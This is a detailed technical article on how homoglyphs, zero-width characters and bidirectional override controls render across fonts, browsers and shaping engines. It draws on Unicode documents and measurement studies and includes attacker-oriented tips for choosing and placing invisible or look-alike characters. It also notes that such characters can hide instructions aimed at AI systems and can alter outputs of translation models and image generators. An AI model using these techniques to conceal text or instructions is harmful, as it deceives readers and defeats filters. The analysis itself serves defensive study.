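The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of intentional homoglyphs and confusables with UTS #39, its technical standard on security mechanisms. The shorter list, intentional.txt, contains characters whose glyphs "would probably be designed to be identical in shape" within any one typeface that has a harmonised design. This doesn't guarantee that a Latin letter in one font will match a Cyrillic letter in another.

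A review draft from IANA (2016), which manages the top level of internet domain names, starts from the intentional list and adds a few characters that most common fonts draw identically. According to its comments, 13 of the 26 lowercase Latin letters are identical to a letter in another script: a, c, d, e, i, j, o, p, q, s, w, x and y. The matches for g, h, l, n and u are mostly less reliable, and b, f, k, m, r, t, v and z have none. An attacker who used only the reliable pairs could replace five letters of "paypal" but not the "l".

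Some characters that should look identical differ in practice. For example, IANA notes that the Latin small capital "ɪ" (U+026A) and the Cyrillic letter palochka (U+04CF) are often distinct.

Software uses the longer list, confusables.txt, to check whether people could mistake one name for another, for example when someone registers a username. The software replaces each character with a standard representative and treats two strings as confusable if the results match, regardless of font or text size.

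The way the Consortium compiled the list also makes it a poor guide to any particular font. Contributors gathered candidates, partly by searching many fonts for characters with identical glyphs. The Consortium then examined them in common fonts, including those that the major operating systems use for menus and address bars. It removed a pair only if the two characters always looked distinct at common sizes, so a pair stays on the list even if it matches in only one of these fonts.

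Some pairs are on the list only because both characters are confusable with a third. The list equates the ordinary "i" with the dotless "ı" because the two look the same under an acute accent, although readers can tell the unaccented letters apart. The Consortium accepts such pairs because scoring the similarity of every pair would take much more data and computation.

Suzuki and colleagues compared the list with people's judgements in *ShamFinder* (2019). Twenty-eight participants rated 30 listed pairs with lowercase Latin letters, and other ratings covered 100 pairs ShamFinder had selected for their small pixel difference. Both groups had a median rating of 4, or "confusing". The mean was slightly above 4 for ShamFinder's pairs and slightly below for the listed ones. These ratings support both lists as collections of similar characters, but two characters can be confusing without looking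 identical.

### What Unicode's security documents say about fonts

The Unicode Consortium's UTS #39 warns that two characters or strings "may only be confusable in some fonts". It also says that confusability can't be an exact science.

In a 2023 draft of the standard, the Unicode Consortium also notes that italics can change which letters match. The Cyrillic letter "т" (U+0442) looks like a small capital "T" in upright type and like a Latin "m" in italic type. Italicising a word can therefore reveal one substitution and hide another. The Consortium adds that interface fonts tend to have no serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, because the text has to be legible with few pixels. This makes more characters look alike where people read web addresses and usernames.

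The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (UTR #36) defines two strings as visually confusable if people easily mistake one for the other in common fonts, at small sizes and at typical screen resolutions. "Small" means a total height of 9 to 12 pixels for most scripts. A modern phone may use two or three times as many pixels for text of the same physical size, so some pairs that met the definition on an older screen may no longer meet it.

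By the report's rough count, the digit "1" and the small letter "l" looked essentially identical in about 30 percent of the fonts on the computer used to write it. Even this pair, among the most familiar look-alikes, differed in most of the fonts. The count covers only one machine, and the report was last maintained in 2014, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice, which warns that some of the report's advice may now be misleading.

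Renderers can also make different strings look alike when the designs of their characters don't suggest it. If a second umlaut follows "ä", the renderer should stack it above the first. According to UTR #36, common fonts instead drew the two umlauts on top of each other, which could hide the extra one. In a Tamil example from UTS #39, the letters "sha" and "sa" normally look quite different, but the word "shri" can begin with either, and the two spellings look exactly the same on some very common platforms.

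### Greek rho and Latin "p"

The most detailed font-by-font measurements come from a software developer's blog. In 2026, paultendo used confusable-vision to compare characters in the fonts that come with macOS. Greek rho, "ρ" (U+03C1), and Latin "p" show how much the result can vary:

| Font | Type of design | SSIM of rho and "p" |
|---|---|---|
| Copperplate | Small capitals | 1.00 |
| Verdana | Sans-serif | 0.97 |
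| Menlo | Sans-serif, monospaced | 0.97 |
| Arial | Sans-serif | 0.91 |
| Tahoma | Sans-serif | 0.78 |
| Georgia | Serif | 0.55 |
| Courier New | Serif, monospaced | 0.49 |
| Zapfino | Calligraphic | 0.17 |

In Arial, Latin "p" and Greek rho are both a vertical stroke and a bowl. In a serif font, the Latin "p" usually has a serif at the foot of its stem, while the rho often ends plainly or with a curve. paultendo attributes the low score in Courier New to its serifs and monospaced proportions. Menlo is also monospaced and scores 0.97, so the serifs are the more likely cause. In Copperplate, small letters are reduced capitals, and capital rho has the same shape as capital "P", which probably explains the perfect score.

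As with Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а", the way the program positioned the glyphs may have lowered these scores. For rho, the pattern across serif and sans-serif fonts makes a real difference in shape more likely, but the exact numbers may be inaccurate.

For an attacker replacing a "p", the Cyrillic letter "р" (U+0440) is a better choice than the Greek rho. IANA's draft describes the Cyrillic letter as identical to the Latin one and doesn't include rho. Modern Cyrillic type took much of its style from Latin type, and designers commonly reuse the Latin outlines for letters such as "а", "е", "о" and "р". Small Greek letters traditionally have more curves and fewer serifs, so a designer who follows that tradition will draw a rho that differs from a "p".

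### How many pairs match in each font

paultendo built the collection of pairs in two steps. The first took 1,418 pairs from the confusables list, of which 1,341 had a font on the computer that could draw them. The program made 235,625 comparisons, and only 49 pairs scored 0.7 or higher. That figure is probably an average across fonts, because many more pairs reach 0.7 in their best font.

In the second step, described in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo searched for similar characters missing from confusables.txt. The search started with 23,317 letters and numerals, excluding Chinese characters and Korean syllables. The computer had a font for 12,555 of them. The program compared these with the 26 lowercase Latin letters and the ten digits, using a quick image fingerprint to discard poor candidates before calculating SSIM. It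 found 793 new pairs that scored at least 0.7.

Only 21 of the new pairs scored 0.95 or higher, while 526 scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold of 0.7 is too low for an attack that readers shouldn't notice, because letters that differ by a dot can score higher. Nearly half of the new pairs involve "l", "i" or "j", because a plain vertical stroke occurs in many unrelated scripts.

Many of the highest scores also depend on an unlikely combination of fonts. For characters in unusual fonts, the program selected the Latin letter from whichever font gave the closest match. For example, the zero of the Pahawh Hmong script scored 0.986 against "l", with the zero in a Noto font and the "l" in Skia. A reader would see that match only if the surrounding text were in Skia.

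paultendo then scored 903 pairs, including the 793 new ones, separately in 74 fonts:

| Font | Pairs with a score | Pairs at 0.7 or higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 282 | 239 | 84.8% |
| Tahoma | 222 | 196 | 88.3% |
| Menlo | 253 | 185 | 73.1% |
| Courier New | 216 | 108 | 50.0% |
| Georgia | 138 | 102 | 73.9% |
| Verdana | 117 | 89 | 76.1% |
| Zapfino | 109 | 6 | 5.5% |

The number of high-scoring pairs ranges from 6 in Zapfino to 239 in Arial. How closely one pair matches in a font doesn't predict that font's total well. For example, rho and "p" match much better in Verdana than in Georgia, but Georgia has more high-scoring pairs overall.

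The percentages don't give the chance that an arbitrary pair of confusables will match, because most of the 903 pairs were included for having scored 0.7 or higher in the earlier search. The totals also depend on which characters a font contains and which fonts the program had tried. Arial had scores for only 282 of the 903 pairs, and paultendo warns that a missing score may reflect missing data.

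The results also depend on the measure. *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, paultendo's later search based on font outlines, reported 249,976 pairs across 245 fonts at a deliberately broad threshold. Only 102 remained after paultendo kept the high-confidence pairs usable in domain names.

These searches show that the confusables list is incomplete as well as too broad. It may be incomplete because the Consortium concentrated on characters that it allows in identifiers, such as usernames, and relied on volunteers to suggest others. paultendo's explanation, that the Consortium derived the list from formal relationships between characters, is less likely because the Consortium says it examined fonts. Deng and colleagues point out that no list can cover every case because there are infinitely many strings.

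Some scripts give an attacker far fewer homoglyphs to use. paultendo's *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers* compared 66 pairs of scripts and found no matches at 0.7 for 30 of them. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, had matches only with Thai and Georgian. An attacker altering a Hindi text would find few look-alikes in other scripts, although characters within Devanagari may still resemble each other.

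### The same pairs in three browsers

The June 2026 dataset from Whisper Security adds fonts missing from paultendo's macOS measurements. It covers three combinations of font and rendering software:

- Roboto and Noto, for Chrome on Android
- San Francisco, for Safari on Apple devices
- Segoe UI, for Edge on Windows

The company drew each pair with HarfBuzz and FreeType, Core Text or DirectWrite. Only 400 of the dataset's 2,402 pairs, about one in six, are confusable in all three settings.

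Even these 400 may not all be identical, because the dataset counts at-a-glance matches as well as near-identical ones. A careful reader would therefore find at most 400 that they couldn't tell apart in any of the three settings. The dataset also can't be used to separate the effect of the fonts from that of the rendering software, because both change from one setting to the next.

Neither this dataset nor paultendo's includes a test with readers, and their totals aren't directly comparable because they use different pairs, scores and thresholds. Both show that the similarity of homoglyphs depends on the font, which the academic literature usually states without measuring. For example, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) write in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* that it depends a lot on the font.

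### When the renderer needs a second font

The differences described so far come mainly from how designers draw the letters. Font fallback can produce a larger difference, even for pairs on the intentional list.

Many websites use fonts that contain only Latin letters to make their pages load faster. When the text contains a Cyrillic "а", the browser has to take it from another font, and it can then stand out from the Latin "a"s.

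A homoglyph drawn in a fallback font can still go unnoticed. If the page uses Helvetica and the fallback font is Arial, the difference may be too small to notice at normal sizes. paultendo's scores depend on which fallback fonts macOS chose during the test, so another version of macOS could produce different scores.

Rare characters may also be missing from a computer's fonts. In paultendo's second search, the test computer had no font for almost half of the candidates (10,762 of 23,317). A reader on such a computer would probably see a missing-character box. Cyrillic is a much safer source of homoglyphs because most widely used fonts include it.

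Struppek and colleagues asked image generators for pictures such as "A photo of an actress" and replaced the "o" in "of" with a similar character from another script. The pictures changed to reflect stereotypes associated with that script. Their examples for this prompt use Korean, Oriya and Arabic characters, which many Latin fonts lack, so the replacement will often come from a second font. The researchers accept that small differences are visible in a direct comparison, but argue that readers usually have nothing to compare the text with. Readers usually don't have the original sentence, but they can still compare an odd letter with its neighbours, which is easy if the word or line contains another "o".

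### Spacing within a word

If a Cyrillic letter splits a word into two runs, the loss of kerning between them can be visible even when the Cyrillic and Latin letters have identical outlines. In a font that tightens the gap between "A" and "V" by 7 percent of the text size, replacing the "A" with its Cyrillic lookalike would move the "V" and every letter after it by about one pixel in 16-pixel text and by more than three pixels in a 48-pixel heading.

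An attacker can avoid the split by replacing every letter. UTS #39 gives the example of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters as "ѕсоре". The renderer can then keep the word in one run and apply the font's spacing for Cyrillic. If the font has no Cyrillic, the whole word comes from the second font, so no single letter stands out. This takes five changes instead of one, and it works only for words whose letters all have a counterpart.

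### Proportional and monospaced fonts

When an attacker replaces two letters with one, as in the well-known swap of "m" for "rn", the word can stay about the same width in a proportional font, where letter widths vary. In a monospaced font, such as those that most programmers use, every letter has the same width, so the swap makes the word one letter narrower.

paultendo, in *"oy" is ѹ*, compared all 676 pairs of small Latin letters with about 133,000 single characters in 245 fonts. "rn" came close enough to "m" to count as a match in 95 fonts. On a scale where 0 means identical outlines, the closest match scored 1.5 and the one in Arial scored 3.3. The threshold of 15 was generous. It also matched "re" with "m" in 108 fonts, and paultendo acknowledges that people wouldn't confuse those. The number of fonts in which "rn" could fool a reader is therefore probably well below 95.

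The search found no matches in the monospaced fonts Courier New, Menlo, Monaco, Andale Mono and PT Mono. It could not have found any, because the program rejected pairs of clearly different widths, and two monospaced letters are always twice as wide as one. Readers can also see the difference in width, since the swap makes the word one column shorter.

Proportional fonts also differ from one another. The letters "oy" and the old Cyrillic letter "ѹ" (U+0479) have identical outlines in Helvetica, with a score of 0.000, but their score is 3.5 in Arial, which many people can't tell from Helvetica. The pair isn't in Unicode's confusables list.

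Monospaced fonts give much less protection when a single letter replaces another. They may even help the attacker, because the replacement has the same width as the original and there is usually no kerning for the swap to change. In paultendo's measurements, Menlo has 185 high-scoring pairs, more than Georgia or Verdana. A monospaced font helps the reader mainly when it lacks the substituted character, because the character then comes from another font and may have a different width, which would misalign the rest of the line.

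### One font or many?

A website that wants to block deceptive usernames needs to find every pair of characters that could fool its users, but if it controls the font, a list for that font is enough. paultendo offers such lists for use in software. The Arial list contains 239 pairs, compared with 1,397 in the general list for all fonts. Part of the difference comes from 248 pairs between non-Latin scripts, which paultendo left out of the single-font lists because they lacked per-font scores.

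Many websites name several fonts in order of preference, and the browser uses the first one available. Such a site needs a combined list of every pair that matches in at least one of those fonts. paultendo recommends using each pair's highest score across the fonts. For email, the general list is the better choice because the sender can't predict the recipient's font. A website's notification emails may also include usernames, so controlling the font on the site isn't always enough.

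An attacker with a known target doesn't need homoglyphs that match in every font. If the target reads everything in Arial on one type of computer, the homoglyphs only have to match in that setting, even if they match poorly in Georgia.

The hardest claim to support is that readers can't see a substitution in any common font. A researcher who makes it needs pairs that match in every font, and should use each pair's lowest score, which for rho and "p" is 0.17 instead of 1.00. In Whisper Security's data, only the pairs that are near-identical in all three settings qualify. The union would be misleading because it includes pairs that match in one font and differ in all the others.

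## When do zero-width characters become visible?

A reader can notice a zero-width character if the renderer draws a box or other shape for it. More often the renderer draws nothing, but the character changes a neighbouring letter, the spacing or where a line breaks. Real attacks have depended on people missing these signs. According to *Fall of Giants*, the security company Avanan found in late 2018 that phishers were putting zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

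### The default-ignorable property

Unicode gives some characters a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. The property matters when a renderer doesn't support a character, for example because no font has a glyph for it. The Unicode Consortium recommends a different treatment for each of three groups:

- **Default-ignorable characters:** the renderer should draw nothing and leave no gap. The group includes the zero-width space, the joiners, the word joiner, the soft hyphen, the bidirectional controls and the variation selectors.
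- **White space:** the renderer should leave a blank gap.
- **All other characters:** the renderer should draw a missing-character shape, such as a box or the character's hexadecimal code.

Some characters that sound invisible are not default-ignorable. Backspace and most other control characters belong to the third group, so a renderer that can't interpret them should show a box. But in *Characters that should be displayed?*, a 2014 mailing-list discussion, one participant noted that no major browser displayed them.

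The property also covers only the character's own appearance. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) write that default-ignorable characters ordinarily have no visible glyphs of their own, "although they may have an effect on the display of other characters" (*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*).

### What HarfBuzz, DirectWrite and Core Text do

According to HarfBuzz's *Setting buffer properties*, the library normally hides each default-ignorable character by replacing it with a space glyph of zero width, even if the font has its own glyph for it. The program that calls HarfBuzz can instead choose another glyph, remove the characters or, for troubleshooting, keep the font's own glyphs. A box can therefore appear in one program but not in another, even when both use HarfBuzz with the same font.

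This replacement originally needed a font with a space glyph. Kew, in *improving hb_ot_hide_default_ignorables*, proposed deleting the invisible character when the font has none.

In Microsoft's DirectWrite, whether a zero-width character becomes visible can depend on which of two layers a program uses. Sivov (2015), in *Unicode ignorables treatment*, found that on Windows versions from Vista onwards, the lower layer returned the missing-character glyph, with a nonzero width, for two bidirectional controls. The higher layer, which most programs should use to draw text, reported a width of zero for the same characters. A program that uses the lower layer directly has to hide them itself.

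Microsoft then added empty, zero-width glyphs for some of these controls to the Windows 10 version of Tahoma. Sivov points out that this hides the problem until a program uses the lower layer with another company's font. The tests checked glyph numbers and widths, not pixels, and covered only bidirectional controls.

The evidence for Apple's Core Text is indirect. In May 2017, Maxfield's *Unicode characters which can't be rendered in any font are invisible* changed how the WebKit browser engine treats characters that no font can draw. WebKit would continue to leave default-ignorable characters undrawn, "because this is what CoreText does". But three months later, Maxfield reported that WebKit might still draw the missing-character glyph for U+200B, U+2060 and U+FEFF. WebKit's developers later fixed an error that made bidirectional controls visible.

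Some programs use their own lists of characters to hide instead of relying on Unicode's default-ignorable property. WineHQ's replacement for DirectWrite uses a hand-written list that includes U+200B to U+200F. Esfahbod's *Displaying zero-width characters* gave a list of 18 characters for Pango, including the soft hyphen but no variation selectors or tag characters. An attacker who uses a rarer default-ignorable character is more likely to encounter a program that doesn't hide it.

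Browsers can differ in whether they show Korean filler characters, which stand in for a missing letter in a syllable and are default-ignorable. In *Unicode Characters U+FFA0, U+3164, U+115F, U+1160 not showing in body text*, kazabana.tsukime reported that Firefox 88 hid four of them, while Chrome 90 and Edge 90 on Windows and Safari on an iPhone showed them. Firefox hid them even with fonts that had visible glyphs for them, such as Unifont.

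Firefox could also draw boxes for two of these fillers in a row when a web page listed Times New Roman before a Korean font, because the browser first tried a font without proper support for them. According to the bug report, putting the Korean font first avoided the boxes. The same text could therefore look different on two websites in the same browser.

### Ligatures, kerning and letter spacing

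An invisible character may change how the letters on either side are shaped. U+200C breaks ligatures such as "fi". U+200D can have the opposite effect because it signals the renderer to use the closest connection the font offers, which may produce a ligature that the font has but doesn't normally use.

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, U+200B, U+2060 and U+FEFF shouldn't affect ligatures. Whether they do depends on how the engine searches for ligatures. If a font's ligature table contains the sequence "f", "i", an extra character between the two letters prevents an exact match, so the engine has to skip it to find the ligature. The engine also has to skip it when kerning, or the rest of the word shifts slightly, as it can when the script changes.

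An engine can't skip every invisible character, because some change how nearby letters are shaped. Esfahbod gives the example of U+200D in the Sinhala script, where removing it would produce the wrong letters. He warns that treating "all these weirdos similarly" could be dangerous.

Letter spacing can also reveal U+200B. Designers sometimes add space between the letters of a heading, and software may do so to fill a justified line. The Unicode Consortium says that the "zero width" in the character's name "should not be understood too literally", because the normal letter spacing should still appear between the letters on either side. If that spacing is 2 pixels, a renderer that wrongly omits it at U+200B would put those two letters too close together. A renderer that adds it after both the first letter and U+200B would make the gap 4 pixels wide.

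An invisible character can also affect the layout of a whole line. If the main font lacks the character, the browser may look for it in a second font. According to WebKit's developers, this search can give the line the wrong height or baseline, even though the second font adds no visible glyph.

More rarely, a zero-width character can change how a fraction is displayed. Unicode has a fraction slash (U+2044), which lets a renderer draw the digits around it as a small fraction. Any default-ignorable character, including U+2060, interrupts the run of digits. If someone stores 13⁄16 with U+2060 between the "1" and the "3", a renderer that follows the standard would make a fraction only from the 3 and the 16. The reader could see "1" followed by "3⁄16" and read it as one and three sixteenths.

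### "Transfer" in a wide window and a narrow one

U+200B is meant for languages such as Thai and Khmer, but it also permits a line break in English. If an attacker inserts U+200B after "trans" in "Please confirm the transfer today," the word "transfer" has nine code points instead of eight.

In a window wide enough for the whole sentence, the two versions normally look identical. In a monospaced font and a window 25 characters wide, they break differently:

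```
Original                    With U+200B

Please confirm the          Please confirm the trans
transfer today.             fer today.
```

No hyphen appears because U+200B permits a line break without adding anything to the text. The word "transfer" splits after "trans" only at widths of 24, 25 and 26 characters. From 27 characters, the whole word fits on the first line. From 18 to 23, "trans" doesn't fit, so both versions move the whole word to the second line. Screenshots at 20 and 40 characters would therefore show no difference between the versions.

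The number of line widths that split the word here equals the number of letters after U+200B, which is three. If the word is equally likely to start anywhere on an 80-character line, the chance of a split is roughly 3 in 80, or about 4 percent. With five altered words of this kind, the chance that at least one splits is about 17 percent, or about 32 percent on a phone with 40 characters per line. Rotating the phone or changing the text size moves the line breaks and gives the reader another chance to see a split.

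An attacker can make a word less likely to split across lines by putting U+200B just before its last letter, but if the word does split, that letter appears alone on the next line. U+200C and U+2060 avoid the problem because neither allows a line break.

U+2060, the word joiner, prevents line breaks. It usually changes nothing inside an ordinary English word, since the renderer wouldn't break the word there anyway, but it can matter beside punctuation. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "base+delta", a word joiner after the "e" prevents a break before the plus sign. If the renderer would otherwise have broken the line there, more of the expression moves to the next line.

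The soft hyphen, U+00AD, is closer to U+200B because it also permits a break inside a word, but the renderer usually adds a hyphen, so "transfer" becomes "trans-" and "fer". Readers are used to hyphenated words, so they may not find this odd unless no other line in the text ends with a hyphen. The position still matters, because a soft hyphen shows nothing until a line breaks there. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther".

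The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) moves the soft hyphen to a different line-breaking class, so old and new software may break the same text in different places.

### Arabic, Persian and Indic text

Zero-width characters that are nearly always invisible in English can be obvious in other scripts. Arabic letters usually join to their neighbours and change shape depending on whether they do. If an attacker inserts U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, between two joined letters, it disconnects them, changing both their shapes and sometimes opening a gap between them. After a letter that never joins to the next one, such as alef, U+200C normally has no visible effect. An attacker therefore has to choose where to insert it in Arabic text letter by letter.

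U+200D, the zero-width joiner, can change how Arabic text looks. Between two Arabic letters that already join, it should leave them connected, but it prevents them from forming a ligature. At the end of a word, it can give the last letter the shape it would have before another letter. *Fall of Giants* mistakenly calls U+200C the zero-width joiner. This makes no difference to a reader of English, but the two characters have nearly opposite effects in Arabic.

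Persian, which uses the Arabic script, needs U+200C for normal spelling. In "mi-khāham" ("I want"), for example, it separates the prefix from the verb without adding a space. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* that Persian uses the character extensively for certain prefixes, suffixes and compound words, but that it is "invisible and useless in most other languages". An attacker could also delete one from a Persian text, which would visibly join the letters on either side.

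This ordinary use makes it harder to defend against the attack. The Consortium says that searches and spell-checkers should normally ignore the joiners, but warns that removing all of them can lose distinctions that matter to users, especially in Indic scripts. A filter that deletes every zero-width character would also introduce spelling errors into Persian comments.

In Indic scripts, the joiners control how consonants combine. In Devanagari, the letters "ka" and "ssa" normally form the single shape क्ष when there is a virama between them, a sign that removes the vowel from "ka". With U+200C after the virama, the renderer should show a full "ka" with the virama visible below it, followed by "ssa". With U+200D instead, it should show a shortened half of "ka" beside "ssa". The desktop software project KDE uses both sequences to test its text display. A reader of Hindi could see either change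 without zooming in, but some renderers won't show it because the standard allows them to ignore both joiners.

### Variation selectors and tag characters

A variation selector can change how the character before it looks. For example, U+FE0F can turn a plain symbol into a colourful emoji, which may also be wider. The Unicode Consortium lists the combinations that have an effect. In any other combination, such as a selector after the letter "a", the reader should see only the normal letter.

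The selector can still cause errors in other parts of the software. A user reported to Mozilla that Firefox inserted a space after a Chinese character with a variation selector when a line break followed it in the page's source code. Browsers should ignore a line break between two Chinese characters, but Firefox checked only the code point immediately before the break, which was the selector rather than the Chinese character. Mozilla reproduced the error on macOS, Ubuntu and Windows.

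Tag characters are invisible copies of ordinary keyboard characters. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text but has since deprecated that use. They now follow a plain black flag emoji to spell out the region in a few emoji flags, such as Scotland's. Software that doesn't support the combination should show only the black flag.

Both kinds of character can hide whole messages. There are 256 numbered variation selectors, one for each possible byte value, so someone can store any text as a chain of them after one visible letter. Freytag and colleagues wrote their proposal after other organisations suggested using variation selectors to add invisible metadata to plain text. They also warn that such characters can hide instructions meant for an AI system.

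They propose that renderers should draw the missing-character glyph for "misplaced" default-ignorable characters. These include:

- a variation selector that doesn't directly follow a suitable visible character
- a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence
- in almost all cases, an invisible character that repeats the one before it

Under this rule, a phrase with 250 consecutive copies of U+200D, like the one Boucher and colleagues entered into Google, would show a long line of boxes. Smaller attacks could still pass, since one U+200B in each of five words breaks none of these rules, and neither does a sequence that alternates between U+200B and U+200C. A single variation selector would also stay hidden after a plain "e", but it would show after an "é" stored as one code point, because the proposal excludes characters that Unicode can split into a letter and an accent.

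The Consortium has adopted at least part of this approach in its drafts. The draft summary of version 18.0 lists new requirements for variation selectors, and the Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* mentions related changes to the section on security. Neither mentions a rule that renderers must show other misplaced characters as boxes. Such a rule would take time to reach readers, because older software would keep hiding the characters.

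Individual programs can make these characters visible. HarfBuzz has added a setting that specifies which glyph to show when a font doesn't support a requested variation, and some code editors mark invisible characters.

### The main characters compared

| Character | Intended behaviour | Known exceptions and visible traces |
|---|---|---|
| U+200B, zero-width space | Draws nothing and permits a line break | Can split a word without a hyphen or disturb letter spacing |
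| U+200C, zero-width non-joiner | Separates letters that would otherwise join | Breaks Latin ligatures and changes letter shapes in Arabic and Indic scripts |
| U+200D, zero-width joiner | Requests a closer connection between letters, or combines emoji | Can add a Latin ligature, prevent an Arabic one or change an Indic consonant |
| U+2060, word joiner | Draws nothing and forbids a line break | Can move a line break or interrupt a fraction |
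| U+FEFF, zero-width no-break space | Marks the byte order at the start of a file, and elsewhere acts like U+2060 | Software may remove it at the start; WebKit could draw a box for it in 2017 |
| U+00AD, soft hyphen | Draws nothing unless a line breaks there | Usually adds a hyphen at the break |
| Variation selectors | Choose a listed variant of the preceding character, and otherwise do nothing | Can produce an emoji; in Firefox, could cause an extra space in Chinese text |
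| Tag characters | Specify certain emoji flags | A plain black flag appears if the software doesn't support the sequence |

### Blank characters that have width

Some attacks use unusual spaces, which are blank but take up room. The no-break space (U+00A0) has the same width as an ordinary space, while the en space (U+2002) and thin space (U+2009) have different fixed widths. All three belong to Unicode's white-space group, so a renderer should leave a gap for them even if the font has no glyph.

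An attacker can replace an ordinary space with a no-break space without changing the width of the line. But the no-break space keeps the two words on the same line, so a narrow window can reveal the difference. Inserting either kind of space inside a word leaves a visible gap at any window width. An attack program that selects characters for their blank glyphs would accept both spaces, so it also needs to check character widths.

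Wen and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe U+200C as "effectively a space character". U+200C has no width, and according to the standard it has no effect on word or line breaks.

Unicode treats the Korean fillers as default-ignorable, but some fonts give them width or a visible shape so that they can hold a place in a syllable. In a HarfBuzz mailing list discussion titled *please remove U+115F U+1160 from default_ignorable*, one participant argued that software should ignore a filler only when it stands alone.

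### What a test needs to vary

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes one of the few practical checks, in which invisible characters rendered identically on Android and iOS after delivery by text message. Such a check can rule out boxes only on the phones and in the messages tested, and a word with an inserted U+200B could still split across lines at another text size.

A more complete test would draw the original and altered strings in the same rendering environment and compare them at every window width, since the "transfer" example fails at only three. It would place each zero-width character between letters that form a ligature, between letters with kerning and in letter-spaced text. For Arabic-script and Indic languages, it would also include joined letters and consonant clusters, preferably from the text the attacker wants to change.

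U+2061 (function application), which none of the attacks described so far uses, may be the best candidate for leaving text visibly unchanged in many environments. It marks a mathematical function in stored formulas, and the Unicode Consortium says it has no effect on display. A renderer could still draw a box for it, or fail to skip it when looking for a ligature, so it would need the same test.

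## Do reordering and deletion characters hide text everywhere?

Reordering attacks work in most software that can display Arabic or Hebrew inside English text, although paragraph direction or window width can expose them. Deletion attacks work in terminals, but web browsers show the extra letters.

### How the renderer works out the display order

The Unicode Consortium (2025) defines the Bidirectional Algorithm in UAX #9, an annex to the Unicode Standard. The algorithm processes one paragraph at a time and gives each character a number called an embedding level. Text runs left to right at even levels and right to left at odd levels. In an English paragraph, the English text is at level 0, an Arabic quotation is at level 1, and an English name inside that quotation is at level 2.

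After breaking the paragraph into lines, the renderer reverses parts of each line. It starts with the highest level on the line and reverses every unbroken stretch of characters at that level or above. It then repeats this for each lower level, down to the lowest odd one.

The first letter of a paragraph normally sets its text direction. Software can also set the direction explicitly, as Arabic and Hebrew websites usually do for whole pages.

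Writers can change the levels with three kinds of control:

- Embeddings (U+202A and U+202B) mark a stretch of text as left-to-right or right-to-left, but each character in it keeps its own direction.
- Overrides (U+202D and U+202E) also force every character in the stretch to run in the chosen direction.
- Isolates (U+2066 to U+2068) resemble embeddings, but the text inside them can't affect the order of the text outside.

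U+202C ends an embedding or an override, and U+2069 ends an isolate. Any embedding, override or isolate still open at the end of the paragraph ends there.

### The account number in different settings

The account-number example from Boucher and colleagues needs only one control character:

```
Stored    Send money to account [U+202E]4321
Level     0000000000000000000000        1111
Display   Send money to account 1234
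```

The override puts the digits at level 1 and makes them run right to left, so the renderer reverses them once. An embedding (U+202B) would not work here. Digits run left to right even in Arabic and Hebrew, so the algorithm would raise them to level 2. The renderer would then reverse them twice, and the reader would see 4321.

The reader sees something else if the software or the paragraph changes:

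| Setting | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Algorithm applied, left-to-right paragraph | Send money to account 1234 |
| Algorithm applied, right-to-left paragraph | 1234 Send money to account |
| Algorithm not applied, control hidden | Send money to account 4321 |
| Algorithm not applied, control drawn as a box | Send money to account □4321 |
| Control removed before display | Send money to account 4321 |

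In a right-to-left paragraph, the words and the reversed digits form two blocks, and the first block goes on the right. The unaltered sentence keeps its normal order there, because the algorithm treats digits after an English word as part of the English text. A reader on a Hebrew website would therefore see a difference. An attacker can prevent this by putting U+2066 at the start of the sentence and U+2069 at the end, which makes the whole sentence a left-to-right isolate.

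If the software removes the control, nothing looks wrong, but the attack fails because the reader and the translation model both get 4321. Numbers are a good target because a reversed account number still looks like an account number, while a word stored backwards would look like nonsense if the control disappeared. Boucher makes a similar point about numbers in his thesis, using an example where one reordering displays account 1234 as 2134.

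The example also leaves the override open, which doesn't matter at the end of a message. If the sentence continued with "today", the reader would see "Send money to account yadot 1234" unless the attacker closed the override with U+202C after the digits. In a plain text file, a line break would also close it, because it starts a new paragraph. Browsers normally treat a line break in a web page's source as a space, so the reversal would continue past it.

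Longer reversals can fail in a narrow window because the renderer breaks the lines before it reverses anything. Suppose an attacker stores "Send money to", then U+202E, then "4321 tnuocca". In a wide window this displays as "Send money to account 1234". In a monospaced font and a window 20 characters wide, the two versions look like this:

```
Original                    With the reversal

Send money to               Send money to 1234
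account 1234                account
```

The reversed version differs from the original at every width from 18 to 25 characters. A reversal within a single word or number avoids the problem, since lines don't normally break there.

### Does the font matter?

Boucher and colleagues call reorderings font-independent, which is correct for the order of the characters. The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines that order from the characters' Unicode properties and doesn't use the font, though the font can still change what the reader sees.

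Reordering controls can appear as boxes with some fonts in programs that use DirectWrite's lower layer. The Unicode standard doesn't say where a visible control should appear after reordering, so one program could put the box before the reordered digits and another program could put it after them.

The font can also matter because the renderer shapes text of each direction separately. Suppose an attacker stores the "fi" in "final" as "if" and reverses it with an override. The shaping engine receives an "i" followed by an "f", so it doesn't apply the font's "fi" ligature. The reader sees the two letters in the right order, but they are separate instead of joined as in the original word. The override also splits the word into runs, which can remove kerning on either side of the swapped letters. In a font without ligatures or kerning for those letters, the two versions can look identical.

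### Do renderers agree on the order?

Besides the test Boucher and colleagues ran in Chromium, we have other reasons to expect renderers to agree. UAX #9 gives exact rules, including a fixed limit on nesting so that all programs get the same result. Overrides are also long established. The Unicode Consortium says it has documented this kind of control since the first version of the standard in 1991. Scammers have used overrides to disguise the file extensions of malware, which works only if the victim's software applies them.

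Isolates are newer. The Consortium added them in Unicode 6.3 and advises writers to use them once they know the target platforms support them. An attack that relies on isolates could therefore fail in older software.

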